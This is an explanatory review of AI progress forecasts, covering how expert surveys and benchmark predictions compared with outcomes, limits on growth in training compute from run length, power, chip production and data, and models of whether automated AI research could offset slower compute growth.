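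The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It also had AI companies' valuations rising sooner than they did. Its revenue forecast, however, was too low. It put the largest AI company's yearly revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Todd adds that the scenario described the timeline its writers thought most likely, which was earlier than their median expectation, so they should have expected progress to be slower than in the scenario. Progress at 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace is still very fast compared with most other forecasts.

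The 2016 expert survey is also evidence that not everyone underestimates AI. When Alexander reviewed it in 2023, six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast, and six had come later or were overdue. Only one outcome fell outside the experts' 90% range. They had been confident that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, but it hadn't.

The 2022 survey did much worse. Nine milestones came early and none came late. That count exaggerates the bias, because every median date was 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late by 2023. The ranges are better evidence, because the experts had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of coming as early as they did. ChatGPT reached five of them three months after the survey, while the experts had expected them to take four to ten years.

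Such surveys are also sensitive to wording. In 2016, Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. When the question was about automating every occupation, the median was 2138. The two questions describe almost the same event. A respondent who gives such different answers probably has no detailed model behind either, so a date that turns out to be correct may be partly luck.

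Expert opinion on these questions has since moved. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents, whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Sarma and colleagues ask whether this shift reflects real learning or an old habit of placing AGI roughly 15 to 25 years in the future. Someone with that habit in 1970 would have expected AGI between 1985 and 1995. Anyone who looked only at forecasts from those decades would conclude that people overestimate AI.

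### How the choice of forecasts affects the verdict

People who review forecasts tend to choose the memorable ones, and different selections give opposite results. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most attention-grabbing public predictions. By September 2026, five had come due and only one was correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four failures were predictions about 2025: that AI would become smarter than any human, that it would write 90% of code and that AI agents would join the workforce. The tournament's superforecasters, by contrast, had given the Olympiad medal only a 2.3% chance.

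The difference comes partly from who makes each kind of prediction. Bold claims attract attention, and many come from company leaders, who have reason to sound optimistic. Contests and surveys also record cautious forecasts that are unlikely to make headlines. A reviewer who starts with the surprising breakthroughs of 2026 and looks for forecasts about them will find mostly underestimates, because overestimates are about events that didn't happen.

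A complete list of predictions avoids some of this selection. The *Predictions* page of the State of AI Report, a long-running industry review, grades the report's yearly predictions, including the wrong ones. It gives a success rate of 44% for hardware and 38% each for investment and geopolitics. Many of the failed predictions were right about direction but wrong about timing. In 2023, the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. That took longer than predicted, but it did eventually happen.

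Contests and surveys that fixed their questions in advance are better evidence than collections of famous predictions. The forecasts for MATH and MMLU in 2022 were mostly too low, as were those from the tournament and LEAP. The AI Digest survey was close on several benchmarks and too high on one. These results suggest that forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress since about 2021, particularly in mathematics and revenue, though not in every case.

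### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can be too low because the inputs grew faster than expected, because they produced more progress than expected, or because the forecaster failed to extend a visible trend. Few forecasters recorded what they expected of the inputs, so most explanations for low forecasts rely on their comments and on what developers later published.

| Forecast | Most likely cause | Evidence |
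|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run (2022) | Faster growth in inputs | Frontier runs had passed the figure for 2030 by early 2026 |
| Bio Anchors (2020) | Faster growth in inputs | Algorithmic efficiency grew far faster than assumed |
| MATH in 2022 | Higher yield from inputs | A model trained on mathematical text, solving problems step by step |
| MMLU in 2023 (Hypermind) | Visible evidence not used | Published methods already implied a higher score |
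| Cybench in 2025 | Trend not extended | Participants cited difficulty and companies' reluctance to report scores |
| Revenue in 2025 | Outdated starting figure and faster growth | The two contributed about equally |
| Time horizon in 2026 | Slower trend chosen | Recent progress was faster than the long-run average |
| A major open problem in mathematics (2024) | Higher yield from inputs | No earlier series of solved problems to extend |

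The explanation for the gain on MATH depends partly on definitions. Google's Minerva, which scored 50.3%, had trained on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. That could count as either a rise in algorithmic efficiency or a higher yield from the same compute, but a forecaster who extrapolated only compute would have missed the gain either way. Steinhardt credited most of the following year's MMLU gain to larger models, but a good part of that year's MATH gain to training GPT-4 on step-by-step solutions.

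Todd blames two errors for the forecasts that underestimated progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also extended low scores in a straight line, but benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, so an increase from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

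FrontierMath shows how far this explanation goes. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 had extended the score along an S-shaped curve to September 2026:

| Starting point in late 2024 | Score at the end of 2025 | Projected score for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 40.7% | 91% |
| 24%, OpenAI's figure for o3 | 40.7% | 55% |
| 18.7%, Epoch AI's figure for o3 | 40.7% | 61% |

The actual FrontierMath score was 94%. Extending a trend that included the jump from o3 would have come very close, but extending one that began just after it would have given a forecast more than 30 points too low. A forecaster in late 2025 could reasonably have treated o3 as a one-time jump. The correct forecast depended on whether another jump of that size was coming, so the error was not simply a failure to extend an obvious trend.

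### Larger training runs and the surprises of 2025

In 2025, AI capabilities improved faster without a clearly larger training run. Time horizons doubled faster than in 2024, although GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5. Grok 4 may have used more, but it wasn't markedly better than its competitors. This record tests a common explanation for unexpected progress, that developers train a much larger model and find abilities that smaller ones lacked.

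Most of the AI Digest median forecasts for 2025 benchmarks were close or too low, even though training runs had stopped growing. If larger runs were the main cause of surprise, those forecasts should have been too high. The announcement of o3, whose gains came largely from a new training method based on reinforcement learning and from longer reasoning, changed expectations most. People who answered before it underestimated FrontierMath scores, while those who answered in the weeks after it slightly overestimated them.

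OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold in 2025, and developers used more of their chips for reinforcement learning, experiments and answering users. These uses could have produced much of the acceleration even though no single training run was clearly larger. The 2025 record is therefore evidence against the size of the largest run as the main explanation, but not against growth in total compute.

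Some forecasters have also estimated the chance of a further acceleration. In a survey in METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute unlikely, so most of the increase would have to come from algorithms. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't settle whether the forecast acceleration will happen, because the finding covers one company and measures capability, not effective compute.

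## Testing how long the input trends can continue

A forecaster who extends past growth assumes that nothing will interrupt it. To test this assumption, the forecaster can split the growth into its components, work out what will limit each one and when, and recalculate total growth without that component's contribution. Training compute has grown 5× per year since 2020 because each year runs get 1.4× longer, chips get about 1.5× faster, and each run uses about 2.4× as many chips.

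### The longest worthwhile run

A developer who wants the best model by a certain date must decide when to start training. An early start allows more computing time, but a late start allows better chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of L years that ends on a fixed date delivers effective compute in proportion to

L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35×. Then g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the growth rates, Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If run lengths keep growing 1.4× a year, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

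| Length of run | Effective compute, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

The table applies the formula to other run lengths. A developer loses at most 6% of the effective compute by choosing any length from six months to a year. Some runs may therefore exceed nine months for other reasons, but two-year runs make little sense.

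The limit also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. If algorithms improve 2× a year, the best length for a training run is about 12 months. At 10× a year it is 4.6 months, and run lengths would have reached it around mid-2025. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) puts the limit at 14 to 15 months, which implies slower progress than Epoch AI now assumes. Growing budgets could shorten the limit further, because a developer who waits can also afford more chips. Epoch AI now gives this effect less weight, since developers can add new chips during a run.

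If run lengths stop growing and nothing else changes, training compute will grow 3.6× a year (5 ÷ 1.4). Over three years it would grow 46-fold instead of 125-fold, and a thousandfold increase would take 5.4 years instead of 4.3. To keep compute growing 5× a year, developers would have to multiply the number of chips per run by about 3.4 each year instead of 2.4, by building faster or by spreading runs over several sites.

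### Room to take a larger share

A laboratory can give its largest training run more chips by moving them from other work instead of buying them. Final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. If a laboratory's total compute grows 2.5× a year and its largest run grows 5×, the run's share doubles every year, rising from 10% to 80% in three years and leaving little for experiments. In 2025, Epoch AI expected that such reallocation could keep training compute growing 5× a year for another one or two years, even if investment slowed.

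Laboratories can also take chips from the rest of the world. Epoch AI illustrated this in May 2026 with two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples. Their share after t years is

20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

or 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. They would have every chip in the world after 5.6 years. Epoch AI puts their actual share at the end of 2025 at 15% to 20%, and starting from 15% would delay each of these dates by one year.

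Slower growth in the world total would bring the limit closer. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, updated in November 2026, reports that compute capacity grew 2.6× in a year. If the world's stock keeps growing at that rate while the two companies quadruple theirs each year, they will pass 80% in 3.2 years, early in 2029 instead of late in 2030. Competitors also shorten the time, since the five largest laboratories together already had almost half of the world's operating compute.

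Once the leading laboratories use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. If chip performance per dollar rises 1.49× a year, capital expenditure (capex) on chips would have to grow about 2.7× a year for that total to keep growing 4× a year. Epoch AI suggests starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world output. At that rate, capex would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of the world's current output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

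If capex keeps growing at its recent rate of 70% a year, new computing power could grow about 2.5× a year. Even if capex stayed flat, the world's stock of compute would grow for years, because companies would keep adding chips and each dollar would buy better ones. A limit on capex would therefore probably slow growth in compute rather than stop it.

### Power, chip factories and data

Larger training runs need buildings, electricity and chips as well as money. Epoch AI studied these physical limits in 2024 and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power supply as the tightest constraint. Starting from xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest runs would reach that size in spring 2029 if they grew 5× a year, or in spring 2030 if they grew 3.6× a year. The study therefore gave little reason to expect a physical limit before the end of the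 decade, though it didn't establish that anyone would pay for such a run.

In 2025 Epoch AI looked at construction times instead. It estimated the lead time, from planning a project to using the result, for different amounts of compute investment by one laboratory:

| Investment | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
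| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

The lead time grows by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in investment. Epoch AI argued that investors would scale up in steps and wait to see the returns on each one, so longer lead times would slow scaling. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, which was growing 2.2× a year. A simple extrapolation put a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but allowing for lead times moved it to around 2035.

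The slowdown hasn't appeared yet. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, faster than the 2.2× growth Epoch AI started from. Anthropic has signed contracts that run for many years, so developers don't always wait for returns before ordering more compute. Some lead times have also become shorter. In 2025, Epoch AI listed Meta's Hyperion data center as due in late 2029 or 2030, but in November 2026 it expected the site to have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Building a gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years, near the low end of the 2025 estimate.

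Power would still become a serious limit within a few years at recent growth rates. OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, after tripling in each of the two previous years. Tripling every year until the end of 2030 would take OpenAI alone to about 460 gigawatts. At a million homes per gigawatt, that would power several times as many homes as the United States has. OpenAI already forecasts slower growth. It expects capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of that year would mean growth of 2.5× a year.

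Chip production has the longest delays. The manufacturer TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024, while a $300 billion investment by one laboratory could require tens or hundreds of millions of chips. Expanding an existing factory takes about two years, mostly because new equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, but Epoch AI expects demand on that scale to require new factories. Growth in the computing power of new chips has already slowed, from about 6× a year in 2023 to 2.5× since 2024.

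Training data grows more slowly than compute. If developers increase model size and data in equal proportion, data grows with the square root of compute, or 2.2× a year when compute grows 5×. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run with as much compute as Grok 4's would use about 40 trillion tokens. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens. If the trend continues, training runs would need more than that once they pass about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, around the start of 2028.

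This date is less firm than the others. Developers can train larger models on the same text, repeat it, or add synthetic text, images and video, though each of these may help less than new human text. Reinforcement learning also uses answers the model generates itself. A shortage of text would therefore limit pre-training first, and developers have already moved much of their effort to post-training.

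### From slower compute to slower capability growth

To predict what slower compute growth would do to capability, a forecaster also needs to know how algorithmic progress would respond. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived an answer from two assumptions:

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments. F can be any smooth function. The exponent λ measures how much more compute speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The second formula doesn't include researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments is what limits research.

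If E grows at a steady rate, A soon settles into steady growth too. On a logarithmic scale, A then grows λ/β times as fast as E. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that a laboratory's training compute and experiment compute both stay at a constant share of its total R&D compute, which gives

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in R&D compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon for each 1% rise in training compute, with algorithms unchanged. Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant as well, which makes F a power law. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A halved rate on a logarithmic scale means, for example, compute growth of 2.2× a year instead of 5×, and a time horizon that doubles every 14 months instead of every 7.

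The derivation relies on two smooth trends over about six years. Anything else that grew steadily over the same period, such as the number of researchers, would fit the data equally well. Whitfill and colleagues therefore checked how much the result depends on leaving researchers out of the model. In a version where researchers contribute about two thirds of research input and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6× a year, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

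Whitfill and colleagues also tested whether γ is constant within model families. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families each contain models that share a training method but differ in compute. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They also measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope for both families and all the benchmarks explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences in level.

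The line flattened somewhat among the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all the Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text, leaving the larger ones with too little data for their size. After an adjustment for this, the single slope explained 95% of the variation, and a curve with declining returns explained 97%. The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive.

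For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by The Information. In that projection, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then slows. They assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030.

| Milestone | Delay compared with simple extrapolation |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
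| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, a milestone two doublings away is delayed by 14 months, and one eight doublings away by 56 months. With declining returns to compute, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven. The delay therefore depends heavily on a curve that is barely distinguishable from a straight line in the data.

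### The record since the forecast

Time horizons have since grown much faster than this model would predict. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or growing 10× a year. If the old relationship still held, OpenAI's compute would also have grown about 10× a year, but it grew about 4× in 2025, and outside forecasts imply a similar rate for 2026.

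The projected dates already look late. METR's highest time horizon for a public model was 27 hours in November 2026. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 2.6 more doublings. At the old rate of one doubling every 7 months, that would happen in mid-2028. Even if the doubling time immediately rose to 14 months, it would happen at the end of 2029, more than three years before the projected 2033. METR had changed its tasks by November 2026, so the comparison is rough, but the changes would have to be very large to close that gap.

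The slowdown in compute growth hasn't happened, so we can't yet tell whether it would slow capability growth in proportion. We can see from past data that the ratio between the two growth rates can change. Reinforcement learning may have increased the gain from each unit of compute, and AI assistance may have increased research labor, which the main version of the model leaves out.

Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for models than 2-minute ones, which is another reason to doubt a constant γ. Part of the trend up to 2025 came from models progressing easily through that range. Growth then sped up when it should have slowed, so the recent acceleration is harder to dismiss as an effect of the scale.

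The acceleration may not extend to all kinds of work. Epoch AI found it on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results for reinforcement learning. It found no clear acceleration on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If these figures are representative, the doubling time of 3.6 months describes progress on well-specified tasks and greatly overstates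 progress on ordinary research work.

### Automated research as an offset

Slower compute growth would matter less if algorithmic efficiency grew faster. If compute growth fell from 5× to 2.5× a year, algorithmic progress would have to double from 3× to 6× a year to keep effective compute growing 15× a year. AI systems that do research could in principle provide this speedup, and METR has found that AI assistance already accounts for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic.

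In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes labor, if a laboratory's compute growth fell from 4× to 2.5× a year, its research labor would have to grow about 4.2× a year instead of 1.6× to keep time horizons growing at the same pace. Hiring people can't sustain that growth for long. A one-time tenfold increase in research labor from AI assistance would cover the gap for a little over two years.

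A gain of that size may already have occurred at one company. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up research labor by much more. Training compute also contributes to overall progress and didn't speed up, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by perhaps two to three times. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor must rise by the square of that speedup, or 4× to 9×. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate for the current gain is 10×. Anthropic staff informally report about 12×. Both figures are very uncertain, and Cotra's depends on METR's conclusion that AI caused most of the acceleration.

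The gains can keep offsetting slower compute growth only if better AI researchers find improvements that produce still better AI researchers. This process is called a software intelligence explosion if it accelerates without additional compute. In the usual model, whether it accelerates depends on how much algorithmic efficiency rises when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if efficiency more than doubles, but each round of improvement is weaker than the one before if efficiency rises by less. Existing estimates fall on both sides of this threshold.

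Anson Ho, in the February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, argues that these estimates have two errors that work in opposite directions. Many assume algorithmic progress of 3× a year, and Ho's own estimate of 10× would raise the returns to research several-fold. But they also count gains from larger training runs as gains from research. If most past gains depended on scale, AI researchers with a fixed amount of training compute would find much smaller gains. Ho came to consider an explosion less likely but far from impossible, and put the chance of five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress in a single year at about 15%. Better training data or reinforcement learning tasks might avoid the problem, since their gains may depend less on scale.

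#### Too little compute for experiments

Economists describe a shortage of experiment compute with a formula that combines two inputs:

pace of research = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute and L is research labor, both relative to their current levels. The parameter ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the square-root rule that Cotra used. When ρ is negative, extra labor helps less and less unless compute grows too. The table keeps K at 1 and gives the two inputs equal weight.

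| Research labor | ρ close to 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.2× | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| 100× | 10× | 6.0× | 1.98× |
| 1,000× | 32× | 10× | 2.0× |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32× | 2× |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a maximum speedup of about 30× for ρ = −0.2, close to the 32× in the table. That limit would eventually stop progress from accelerating, but only once the pace was far above what is needed to offset slower compute growth. With ρ = −1, even unlimited labor could only double the pace.

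Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the strongest bottleneck views refuted, because extra labor has already roughly doubled the pace without a shortage of compute. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, and always found this version of the argument more plausible. The first two columns of the table differ by only about an eighth at a tenfold increase in labor, so we can't tell from the current record which is right. The case against the third column is also weaker if, as Tadepalli argues, AI assistance explains less than half of the acceleration.

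#### Limits on parallel work

Even with enough compute, a million AI researchers may not accomplish much more than a thousand. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard models let research go arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. In practice, some steps have to wait for others. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times.

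AI research has the same problem. Some calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once but can shorten each experiment only so far. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work and combine what they learn. AI systems have an advantage here because copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and produce the same ideas.

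Trammell adds a ceiling to the usual model, which rises as people develop better ways to divide and coordinate research. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual model's result stands.
- If it rises more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation makes progress faster without making it keep accelerating.

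The third outcome could still offset slower compute growth, because that requires a higher rate of algorithmic progress but not an ever-rising one. How much the rate increases depends on how fast the ceiling rises, which researchers have barely studied. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same task, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for a fixed time and recording the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much that group size changes.
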